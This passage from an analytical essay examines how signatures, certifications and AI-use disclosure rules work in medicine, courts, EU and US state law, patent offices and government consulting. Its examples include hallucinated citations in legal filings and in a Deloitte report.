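More experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was incorrect. A rule that only senior professionals may certify AI-assisted work would therefore reduce the problem but not solve it. These percentages are not estimates of error rates in real clinics, because the researchers made up the suggestions and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong on 12 images out of 40.

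Wrong advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than at the start. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that the AI's explanations do not reliably help. If the pattern holds for lawyers, they will tend to check that a case exists, which is quick, and trust the AI's description of it.

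There is less evidence of this kind from coding and almost none from law. Tang and colleagues' small experiment with Copilot had a more hopeful result than the medical studies, but its participants were told to find faults, while the doctors had an inbox to clear.

Better models will not necessarily make reviewers more useful. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less alert because most of the drafts were fine. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 20 of every 100 drafts and doctors miss two-thirds of them. The doctors catch about seven faulty drafts, and about 13 reach patients. If a better model makes serious errors in only two of every 100 drafts and the doctors, now used to good drafts, miss 90% of them, about two reach patients. Patients are much safer, but the doctors now catch only one faulty draft for every 500 they review, while still signing each one and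 perhaps spending as long reading it.

### What a signature needs behind it

A certificate on its own can settle who is responsible. This is useful when several people and a machine have worked on a document, because a court or hospital can identify one person who must answer for it. But it can be unfair to the signer. If most doctors would have missed a particular error, punishing the one who signed the message does little to protect the next patient. The lawyer in *Fivehouse* or *Mata* has much less reason to complain of unfairness, because he or she could have looked up the cases and discovered that they were invented.

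To improve checking, the certificate should name a specific act that the signer either did or did not do. After a quick read, a signer could truthfully certify "I have reviewed this document" but would be more likely to notice that "I have opened every case cited and found the passage I rely on" was false. The second wording also resembles the oath that worked best in the tax game. The act must also suit the likely error. Comparing a draft with the patient's medication list should expose a wrong medicine name. To catch omissions, a doctor might do better to read the patient's message and decide what it requires before opening the AI's reply, though the studies described here did not test that.

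People also need to believe that somebody might check. The exam experiment suggests that supervision works where a signed promise fails, although close monitoring in an exam room is far stricter than anything a court could do. Courts could at least audit a few filings at random. Suppose a lawyer has checked nothing and two of the 20 cases she cites are invented. An auditor who opens five of the 20 at random has about a 45% chance of finding at least one fake. If she has certified that she marked the relevant passage in every case, the auditor can find out that she marked none by asking for one marked copy at short notice. This would also catch a lawyer who checked nothing but whose 20 cases all happened to be real.

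Checking takes time, which is what people hope to save by using AI. A team at Dartmouth College analysed 146,000 real messages between patients and their doctors and compared AI drafts with what doctors would write. The team tested drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as well as smaller models (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved.

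If an AI draft saves a doctor two minutes of writing but takes three minutes to check against the patient's record, a doctor who checks every draft would be quicker without the AI. A hospital that requires a signature but still counts on saving those two minutes is in effect asking its doctors not to check. The same is true of a client who refuses to pay a lawyer for reading the cases. An employer that wants staff to do the checking they certify has to give them time for it, even if that takes up most of the time the AI saved.

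## Declarations in witness statements and expert reports

Nobody can look up what a witness remembers the way they can look up a citation. If a witness says that a car was doing 40 miles an hour, there may be no recording or document to compare with the statement. Courts therefore try to protect the account before it reaches them, mainly by insisting that witnesses use their own words. Some have also begun to introduce declarations that AI was not used. These declarations cover the evidence itself, whereas the American certificates of non-use cover lawyers' research or drafting.

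The English criminal case *R v Gibson* shows why checking the facts in an AI-generated statement is not enough. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, report that a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of an interview with a victim and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that would "make a judge or reader weep". The statement drew on what the victim had said, so a comparison with the transcript might have found few false facts, but it misrepresented how she had said it. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It did not reduce the sentence on this ground, because the sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on two facts from the interview: the offender wore a balaclava, and the victim feared he meant to kill her.

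### Why lawyers' documents are exempt in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council recommends different rules on declaring AI use for evidence and for argument. Its working group consulted in February 2026 and published a final report on 29 October. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would have to turn them into binding rules. Lawyers are already responsible for their pleadings, which set out each side's case, and their skeleton arguments, which summarise the legal points, so they would not have to declare AI use in either.

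In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister in a housing case against a London council cited five decisions that do not exist. She denied using AI. The High Court held that she had either used it or knowingly cited fake cases, and that either would justify starting contempt proceedings, but it referred her to her regulator instead. The judgment rests on long-standing professional duties, which the Civil Justice Council summarises as being honest with the court, not misleading it and not putting forward points that are not properly arguable. A lawyer who relies on an invented case breaches these duties whether or not AI produced it. The penalties range from a public rebuke or a costs order to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

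The Council also doubted that lawyers could reliably say when they had used AI, and expected it to become "difficult to distinguish when AI has been used" as legal software absorbs the technology. The working group's members disagreed about whether AI research software should count. They worried that declarations would raise further questions and delay cases, and that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Most respondents to the consultation accepted the exemption. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Council's June update found a strong consensus that existing professional duties were enough.

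Self-represented litigants have no professional duties or regulator, and the working group's remit did not cover them. The Council suggested in February that a declaration might at least alert judges to invented law, but conceded that litigants might ignore the requirement. Judging by figures from Canada's Federal Court, many probably would. The final report calls for urgent work on guidance for these litigants.

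### What witnesses would declare

English rules already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable, although solicitors usually draft it from an interview. Practice Direction 57AC sets stricter rules for the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes. Under it, a lawyer may draft most of the statement but must not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said, and must sign a certificate about how the statement was prepared.

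In February the Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers who help prepare witness statements for trial in any civil court should declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Respondents worried that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

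The final report changed both the wording of the declaration and the person who makes it. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) describes a declaration by the witness that would cover AI that "generated or influenced" the substance, without ruling out any particular tool. The working group, quoted by Legal Futures, said the focus is on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". The Council also dropped its suggested rule allowing parties to ask the court for permission to use AI.

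A test based on results avoids arguments about which products count as AI, but it is harder to apply honestly. A witness knows whether she used ChatGPT but may not know whether it influenced her account, because that depends on what she would have written without it. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count. If a solicitor uses AI to pick 12 relevant emails out of 40,000, and the witness reads them before giving her account, the software has plausibly influenced what she remembers. But English litigants already use AI widely to search documents, and the Council is very unlikely to have meant to stop witnesses from reading what it finds.

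A witness asked to make the declaration could sign a false one in good faith, because the solicitor knows if their software drafted the statement but the witness may not. The lawyer's existing certificate may help in the Business and Property Courts, but the general rules for other civil courts contain no equivalent. Having both the witness and the solicitor sign would be safer.

A reminder just before signing is more useful for a witness statement than for a brief, because an embellished memory may never come to light. This weakens the objection that the declaration is redundant, which could be made here as commenters made it to the Fifth Circuit about AI certificates for briefs. In support of the objection, Dolan and Hill point out that the Court of Appeal in *Gibson* objected to the corruption of the evidence and not to the technology. They still suggest amending the statement of truth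 so that signers confirm the words are their own and not produced by AI. Their alternative is a statement that AI did assist, which House of Lords committees now require for written evidence.

### What experts would disclose

An expert's opinion should rest on data and reasoning that another expert can examine. The Council would therefore let experts use AI but require them to disclose it if it generated or influenced the substance of a report. The disclosure would need enough detail for opponents and the court to test the evidence. In February the Council wanted experts to name the tool every time. According to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), Justice Joanna Smith, a member of the working group, now expects the declaration to cover the method and the suitability of AI for the task, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. That is mostly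 sensible, since knowing the product's name does little to help anyone judge whether an analysis is right, but an opponent who wants to repeat the analysis will still need the name and version.

In November, Smith urged experts to start disclosing their use of AI immediately, and warned them to expect searching questions in court if they did not. The Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% said they had used AI in their work as expert witnesses.

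Two cases show that AI can damage expert evidence in different ways. Mosby's *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report* describes the American case *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert on AI and misinformation submitted a declaration with fake citations to two academic articles, and the court excluded his testimony. Anyone could have discovered the problem by looking the articles up. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an English family case, an independent social worker used Copilot in assessing a parent and relatives who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and gave the work little weight.

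The second problem is harder to repair. A court can disregard a false reference and still use the rest of a report, but if the opinions come from an AI, the report lacks the social worker's own judgement of the family, which is why the court asked for it. Smith described the main danger as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". If the social worker had raised the use of Copilot before starting, the solicitors could have objected then, and the judge might not have been left with assessments of little value.

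### Two Australian practice notes

*Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations*, a textbook chapter, says New South Wales has the strongest position on AI among Australian courts. The state's Supreme Court brought practice note SC Gen 23 into force on 3 February 2025. The District Court's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted it from the same day, and the Local Court followed in January 2026. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary, a witness statement or affidavit (a sworn written statement) must state that AI was not used to generate its content. The legal publisher By Lawyers notes that the state's court rules now also include a rule on AI in affidavits, rule 35.3B.

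Lawyers in New South Wales may use AI for written submissions, but the author must confirm in the text that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. Mondaq's *Generative AI and a New Era of Legal Technology Governance* adds that the author must check them manually, without generative AI. Experts need the court's permission to use AI to generate a report's content, according to KordaMentha's *Do no Harman Gen AI* (2024). They must also disclose the use and keep detailed records of it. The rules exempt tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe speech or help with formatting.

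The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)*, issued in April 2026, requires disclosure of certain uses of AI but no declaration that AI was not used. Disclosure is required if AI summarised or analysed information on which a witness bases a fact or opinion, or created images or recordings for the court. The same applies to any other use that could reasonably be expected to affect whether the evidence is admissible or what the court does with it. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and briefly explains where and how AI was used.

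For submissions, the Federal Court expects the person responsible to have confirmed that authorities exist "and support the proposition stated", which is clearer wording than Florida's "accurately cited".

A witness in New South Wales who hides AI use has to make a false statement, whereas one in the Federal Court can say nothing. But the Federal Court's notice points to particular passages, which gives the judge something to ask about. The judge can also question a witness who has disclosed nothing, because the court expects everyone to be able to explain, if asked, what AI they used, how and for what purpose.

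### Four hard examples

The table applies the three sets of rules to borderline cases. Some entries are interpretations of general wording that judges have not yet tested.

| What happened | England and Wales (final report's proposals) | New South Wales | Federal Court of Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness dictates and AI tidies the grammar | The witness can sign if the substance is unaffected | The witness can sign if the tool only corrected grammar | No notice unless the changes could affect how the court uses the evidence |
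| A witness writes in another language and AI translates | Unclear; existing rules require a translator to certify accuracy | Unclear, since a translation is newly generated text | Probably a notice |
| A solicitor's software summarises the interview and the summary becomes the statement | The witness cannot truthfully sign | The witness cannot truthfully sign | A notice |
| AI writes an expert's statistical code | Disclosure if the code influenced the substance | Permission and disclosure, if code counts as content | Probably a notice |

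Suppose the witness in the first row dictated "I think he was going quite fast, maybe 40", and the software wrote "He was travelling at approximately 40 mph". The new sentence has better grammar but leaves out most of her doubt. She could no longer truthfully sign the English declaration, and probably not the one in New South Wales. She might still sign in good faith, because she remembers asking only for help with her grammar. Anyone who could hear the original dictation would notice the change at once. Without the dictation, a good cross-examiner might bring out her doubt about the speed but never learn that software had removed it from her statement.

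Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a real asylum appeal that resembles the second row. A witness had written a supporting letter. Asked how he had prepared it, he said that somebody had helped him write it and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a stray sentence at the end, offering to adapt the text "to a formal affidavit format", and asked about AI. The witness said that he had written the letter in Arabic, ChatGPT had translated it, and his daughter had compared the two versions. The other side did not argue that this made the evidence less valuable. The judge regretted that the solicitors who filed the letter had not spotted the sentence.

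The discovery depended on careless copying, and a witness who had deleted one sentence would probably have escaped notice. But it is easier to check a translation's accuracy than to find out who or what produced it, because the original still exists. The Council asked in February whether to allow machine translation if the parties name the tool, so that opponents can check the result with "such a tool" themselves. If they use the same one, it may repeat its mistake, as when ChatGPT told Schwartz that an invented case was real. A second translator, or at least a different program, would be a much better check.

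The solicitor's summary is the most worrying of the four, because the people involved may regard it as office routine and its worst errors may be omissions. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of such tools is already "impacting the integrity of written documents". If the witness said that the light was poor and the summary left this out, she may not notice the omission when she reads a fluent draft. Most of the doctors in the patient-message experiment likewise overlooked what the AI drafts had left out. An opponent could prove the omission only from a recording or the software's logs, which the solicitor holds and English law usually lets the client withhold.

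The Council recognised part of this problem in February, when it wrote that AI-assisted statements could mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or audio of the interview. A duty to keep the recording would probably do more good than the declaration. Others could compare the witness's first account with the statement and detect embellishment by human drafters as well as by software. To protect confidential conversations, a court could order disclosure of the relevant passage only when there was a specific reason to doubt the statement.

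The expert's code is the easiest to test. Suppose an expert in a pay dispute analyses 1,000 employees, and the 950 with a recorded salary earn £40,000 on average. If the code treats the 50 missing salaries as zero, the average falls to £38,000. An opposing expert with the code and the data can find this error whether or not anyone has disclosed that AI wrote the code, and human programmers make the same mistake. Above all, then, the rules should require experts to hand over the code and the data. A false statement about who wrote the code would be hard to prove, but it would matter less. The expert can still be made to explain in the witness box what each step does and why, which is the kind of test that Mirończuk's idea of authorial warrant requires.

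## Health and media laws that waive disclosure after human review

California requires clinics to tell patients when AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed it. The European Union has a similar exemption for AI-written text published to inform the public. Under both laws, human review can replace disclosure, whereas several of the American court orders on AI require both.

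### California's notice to patients

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages containing "patient clinical information", or information about a patient's health. It does not cover messages about appointments or bills. In each covered message, the provider must state that generative AI produced it and explain clearly how the patient can contact a person.

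A letter or email to a patient must display the AI notice prominently at the beginning. An online chat or video must display it throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and end. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*.

These requirements don't apply if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. The reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor or know the patient. The law doesn't define "reviewed" or require anyone to record the review or sign for it.

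AB 3030 lets a clinic send a clinical message that nobody has read, as long as the message includes the required notice, but other laws limit this. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that AI may not practise medicine, which includes diagnosing and treating patients, and that doctors must meet the usual standard of care.

The Medical Board or the Osteopathic Medical Board deals with doctors who break the notice rule. Health facilities and clinics that break it face the penalties for breaching their licensing rules.

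The exemption was a late addition. In April 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) proposed that a reviewed message still carry a notice that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists the full exemption among the amendments made that June. Patients could have told a doctor's own message from an AI draft the doctor had approved under the April version, but the two look the same under the final law.

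The exemption still stands. AB 1979, a newer California law on AI in health care, passed in September 2026, but its title does not list AB 3030's section among those it changes (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026).

### Published text in the European Union

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations and individuals who use AI professionally must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

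A publisher can leave out the disclosure if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in guidelines dated 20 July. The guidelines are non-binding but are meant to influence how national authorities enforce the rules, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision is covered. Private professional correspondence is not, which excludes a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law and would also exclude a doctor's message to a patient.

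The guidelines set a much higher standard for review than California's law does. Human review means "deliberate examination of the substance" by somebody with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must include fact-checking. Editorial control requires an editor or similar authority who can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system does not count, nor does an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text.

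If AI changes the substance after the editor has approved the text, the publisher loses the exemption. That rule would cover an error like the one in the Connecticut briefs, where ChatGPT altered the legal arguments while shortening them. California's law doesn't mention later changes. If a nurse approves a reply and software then rewrites it in simpler language, the clinic should arguably give notice, since nobody has reviewed the version the patient receives.

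The Commission also expects publishers to make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. The name can be a company or a job title, and the details can appear in a website's terms and conditions. Readers can therefore find out who is responsible for an error, but they may never learn who checked the article or whether anyone did. The Irish law firm William Fry concludes in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that publishers will need documented procedures that name who is responsible. Publishers can also sign a code of practice and use it to help show that their review was adequate.

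### Texas asks for both

Two Texas laws require health practitioners to disclose AI use even if someone has reviewed the output. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review every record created with it, following the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell their patients about this use.

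The second law, HB 149, is broader. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires anyone who uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment" to disclose it by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and does not require review.

| | California | European Union | Texas |
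|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers disclosure | An AI-generated message about a patient's health | AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Use of AI in health care |
| Is review compulsory? | Not if there is a notice | Not if there is a notice | Yes, for records created with AI in diagnostic use |
| Does review remove the duty to disclose? | Yes | Yes, if somebody also holds editorial responsibility | No |
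| When the reader learns of the AI use | With each message | With each text | By the first day of treatment |
| Who has to answer for the review | Not stated | Whoever holds editorial responsibility | The practitioner who used the AI |

Texas patients may learn less from their notice than this comparison suggests. Under HB 149, the notice can be a link to a separate web page. It comes only once, so a patient who exchanges 30 messages with a clinic over the following year will not know which ones AI drafted. The required wording, that the patient "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", also suits a chatbot better than a doctor who edits an AI draft. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that Senate Bill 1188 doesn't specify how practitioners should disclose their use of AI.

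The duty to review also has gaps. It covers records created with AI for diagnostic purposes, which might not include a reply explaining how to take a medicine.

### The case for the waiver

The California committee wanted patients to "apply an appropriate degree of skepticism" to instructions from an AI system. It gave the example of a medical assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow 30 tablets of Tylenol. If a nurse has read that message and removed the instruction, the patient no longer needs a warning about it. A warning might do harm by making the patient doubt advice that a professional has approved.

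The waiver also makes the remaining notices more informative. Patients will soon stop reading notices if every message carries one. When only unreviewed messages carry them, a patient who sees one knows that no health professional has checked the message and has good reason to ask before acting on it.

Another advantage of the waiver is that it encourages checking. An ordinary disclosure rule gives authors who fear losing trust a reason to hide their AI use, but California lets clinics lawfully omit the notice if somebody reads the message. Similarly, some advisers in the conflict-of-interest experiments gave up the conflict so that they would have nothing to declare.

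Review and disclosure are also easier to use sensibly when the law doesn't require both. The Commission's examples include storm and public safety warnings written by AI. An agency can release a warning immediately with a notice that AI wrote it, or have an official approve it first and omit the notice. Either seems reasonable, depending on how urgent the warning is.

### Reviews that nobody can see

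These arguments depend on reviewers catching errors, which the doctors in the patient-message experiment mostly failed to do. Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. The Medical Board of California quotes her conclusion that a human in the loop "is not a panacea".

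California's legislators have struggled to write a stricter requirement. An earlier draft of AB 1979 required health professionals to exercise independent judgement when they reviewed and approved an AI system's clinical decisions. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July version required employers only to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals remained able to exercise that judgement. A clinic could meet that standard even if its professionals never exercised it. Opponents had called the bill too rigid for tools that clinics have used for years.

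Even a strict definition of review is hard to enforce without a record. A California patient who receives a clinical message with no notice can't tell whether a person wrote it, AI wrote it and a professional reviewed it, or AI wrote it and the clinic illegally skipped both the review and the notice. Unlike a lawyer who signs a false certification of review, the clinic makes no statement that anyone could later prove false.

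The lack of a record is less serious for published text than for medical messages. Thousands of people may read a newspaper article, and some will know enough to spot a mistake and complain to a publisher they can identify. Usually only the patient reads a clinic's reply, and patients write to doctors because they don't know the answer. The waiver is therefore safer in the EU's law than in California's, and one bad medical message can also do more harm than one bad article.

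California could reduce the problem cheaply by requiring clinics to log who approved each AI draft, when that person opened it and what they changed. The log would show which messages nobody opened, though it wouldn't prove that a reviewer thought about the others.

### Whether patients want to know anyway

Some patients may want to know that AI wrote a message even if a doctor has checked it carefully. In *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter to a state senator, the associations that represent California's hospitals and doctors wrote that "patients want to know" whether messages really came from their providers or from AI (Farouk and Soares, 2024). They cited no survey, but they had little reason to exaggerate the demand for notices that hospitals and doctors would have to provide. The associations were nevertheless neutral on the amended bill, which lets providers send reviewed messages without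 telling patients that AI wrote them.

The bill's author, Assembly Member Lisa Calderon, was also concerned that patients struggle to understand "how their information is being used". Human review doesn't address this concern, because a patient may object to a clinic putting details of a miscarriage or an addiction into an AI system even if the reply is accurate. Telling patients once, before treatment, as Texas requires, addresses it better than a notice on each message, because patients find out before the clinic has used their information.

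If patients react like the participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, a notice could make them less satisfied even with a reply that a doctor has reviewed. But those participants were not patients, and patients may care more about a quick and clear answer than about who drafted it.

Patients can prefer to know that AI wrote a message and also like the message less as a result, so lower satisfaction would not be a good argument against telling them. A trial would need to ask patients separately whether they wanted to be told and what they thought of the reply. It should also include some replies with errors, to see whether a notice led more patients to question them.

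### A clinic that sends 1,000 replies a day

Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a day, and 20 of the drafts contain a serious error. A careful review takes one minute and catches a third of the errors, as in the experiment with doctors. The other figures are assumptions. A ten-second glance catches one error in 20. A notice takes no time to add, but one patient in ten responds by asking staff to confirm the reply, which takes five minutes and always exposes any error.

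| Policy | Staff time per day | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 8.3 hours | 2 | 18 |
| Careful review only | 16.7 hours | 7 | 13 |
| Ten-second review only | 2.8 hours | 1 | 19 |
| Careful review and notice | 25 hours | 8 | 12 |

Careful review takes twice as long as answering the patients' questions but catches more than three times as many errors. Adding a notice to careful review takes another 8.3 hours and catches only about one more error. On these numbers, the waiver makes sense if the review is careful.

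But the ten-second review is by far the cheapest policy, and it leaves slightly more errors than a notice alone. If a glance counts as having "read and reviewed" the message, California law rewards the least safe option in the table by letting the clinic drop the notice. A glance would not meet the Commission's definition, though an inspector would still need some evidence of how long the reviewer spent.

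The result depends heavily on whether patients can recognise a bad reply. If patients who received one were three times as likely to ask about it as other patients, the notice would catch six errors, almost as many as careful review. A patient who has taken the same tablets for years might well notice the wrong name, but few patients would recognise outdated advice on vaccination.

The table also leaves out the harm a notice could do. If 1% of the patients who received a correct reply ignored it because AI had written it, that would be about ten people a day, compared with two whom the notice saved from an error. The 1% is only illustrative, but a small loss of trust across 980 good replies could easily outweigh the benefit.

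A sensible clinic would probably divide its messages. It could spend the same 16.7 hours reviewing the 200 replies most likely to cause harm, at five minutes each, and send the other 800 unreviewed with a notice. California's law permits this, provided that the unreviewed replies don't amount to practising medicine. Requiring both review and a notice for every message would be much more expensive.

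### Enforcement

In 2024 the Medical Board of California expected its costs from complaints about doctors under AB 3030 to be "likely minor". The law firm Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) reported that the two medical boards planned to let people report violations on their websites. The Medical Board's August 2026 analysis mentions the law but doesn't give the number of complaints or penalties. Readers could learn little from a low number anyway, because a patient who receives an AI message without a notice has no particular reason to complain.

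In Texas, the attorney general must run a complaints website for HB 149 and give violators 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Those who don't fix it face penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it doesn't. Patients can't sue under HB 149. Under Senate Bill 1188, a practitioner who fails to disclose AI use or to review AI records faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. A licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence only after three violations.

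Article 50(4) has applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge how authorities will enforce it.

Regulators could learn more from clinics' software than from complaints. A medical board could ask a sample of clinics how many AI drafts each reviewer approved in an hour, since a reviewer who approved 360, for example, spent an average of ten seconds on each.

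## Patent filings and consultants' reports to governments

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) relies on the signature on a legal document and does not generally ask whether AI helped write it, while Canada's Trademarks Opposition Board expects a declaration. Governments that buy reports from consultants can go further than either, because they can set terms in the contract and withhold payment if a report is bad.

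### Two intellectual property offices

Under the USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), there is no general duty to disclose that AI helped draft a document, unless the office asks. Whoever presents the document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, on the same terms as under Rule 11. Trusting an AI tool "is not a reasonable inquiry", so the signer has to read the document and check its facts and citations. Only a person may sign, and a lawyer can't have AI software enter their signature for them.

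The office does require disclosure if the use of AI bears on whether an invention can be patented. In one of the guidance's examples, AI drafts patent claims, which define what the patent covers, and anyone responsible for the application who knows that no human contributed significantly to one of them must tell the office. This is a much better reason to require disclosure than AI's help with the wording, because the extent of human contribution can decide whether the office grants the patent.

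The guidance also covers a problem that an AI notice would not solve. Applicants give the examiner lists of earlier patents and publications that may show the invention is not new. AI makes it easy to produce very long lists in which every item may be real but most are useless. A lawyer who signs the list certifies that he or she has reviewed each item, and should already have removed the clearly irrelevant ones.

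The Trademarks Opposition Board hears disputes about whether a trademark belongs on the Canadian register. Since 4 June 2025 it has expected a declaration, much like the Federal Court of Canada's, in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content. According to the firm Marks & Clerk's *Canadian trademarks year in review*, the aim is to reduce invented case law. Mondaq reports that the declaration must also state that the party or its trademark agent has "reviewed and verified" the AI content and the authenticity of all authorities cited. It therefore covers authorities that a person found as well as those that AI supplied. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada* explains that parties need not declare editing or dictation software.

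If a party's representative cites an invented decision to the USPTO without checking it or declaring the use of AI, the USPTO can act on the citation itself, since anyone who looked it up would have found that the decision did not exist. It can strike the document, refer the representative to its disciplinary office or end the proceedings. In the same situation, the Opposition Board can order the party to pay costs for omitting the declaration, but it must first establish that AI was involved, as the court did in *Hill v. Oklahoma*. If the representative had made the declaration, the invented decision would prove it false, and the Board could order costs for the false declaration. The Board awards costs only in "exceptional cases", according to Mondaq's *CIPO outlines cost framework for trademark opposition proceedings*.

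The American rule is therefore easier to enforce against somebody who conceals AI use, and its penalties are heavier. But the Board has an advantage because each side has a reason to look up the other's authorities. A patent applicant usually has no opponent, and the USPTO accepts some applicants' statements as true without investigating. Applicants may also describe experiments that nobody has carried out, as long as readers can tell them from real ones. If an AI draft blurs that difference, an examiner may have no way of noticing. A notice of AI use could be more useful in a patent application than in a trademark dispute, but only if the examiner had time to ask for the laboratory records.

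### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. Information Age's *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors* describes this as the framework behind automated welfare penalties. Deloitte had to check whether the computer code matched the law and official policy. It charged about A$440,000 and delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, which the department then published.

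Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025). Newsday (2025) reports that he alerted the media, and on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* published academics' suspicions about AI use. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) list the main errors. Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist. It also misspelled a judge's name and quoted her from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

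Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had given AI tools their list of sources and draft citations to complete and format in a set style. They had also used AI to shorten a summary of the court case. According to the letter, people reviewed the output but missed some errors. In a blunter apology on 14 October, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

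The client learned about the AI in stages.

| Date | What Deloitte disclosed |
|---|---|
| During the review | It proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code, and the department agreed |
| 4 July 2025 | It delivered a report that did not mention this use, or the use of AI on the citations |
| 22 August | It told the department that some footnotes were wrong, without mentioning AI |
| 2 September | It told the Department of Finance, which manages the contract's general terms, that AI had worked on the citations and the case summary |
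| 26 September | It sent a corrected report whose methodology sections recorded the agreed use of AI on the code |

Deloitte's covering letter for the corrected report did not list a similar disclosure about the citations, so the new disclosure covered the AI use that the client had approved but not the use that had caused the errors.

In its letter to Finance, Deloitte said it had told the employment department the cause of the errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) denied this on 8 September, writing that Deloitte had "at no point" attributed the errors to generative AI. It added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaching its own policy on telling clients about AI use, so in effect a disclosure rule already applied to the report.

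The department demanded the return of the final instalment, $97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte repaid about $98,000, or 22% of its fee, according to an *Australian Financial Review* story reposted by Media Dragon (2025). It kept roughly $342,000. The partner responsible was leaving the firm. Officials said in December that they could seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's supplier code of conduct. There appears to be no public record of a further repayment.

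Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the Department of Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. The department does not seem to have published a result. Its briefing note *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) mentions that three successive reports to the Senate recorded no breaches of the supplier code, but those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth $2 million or more, so they would not have included a breach on this contract.

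### Would a notice have led the department to check?

The department knew that AI had helped with the code but did not look up the sources before accepting the report. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine concerned broken links in footnotes, so someone had evidently tested the links, but the invented books attributed to Crawford had none. The department had given itself until the next day to comment, and the final report was due two days later.

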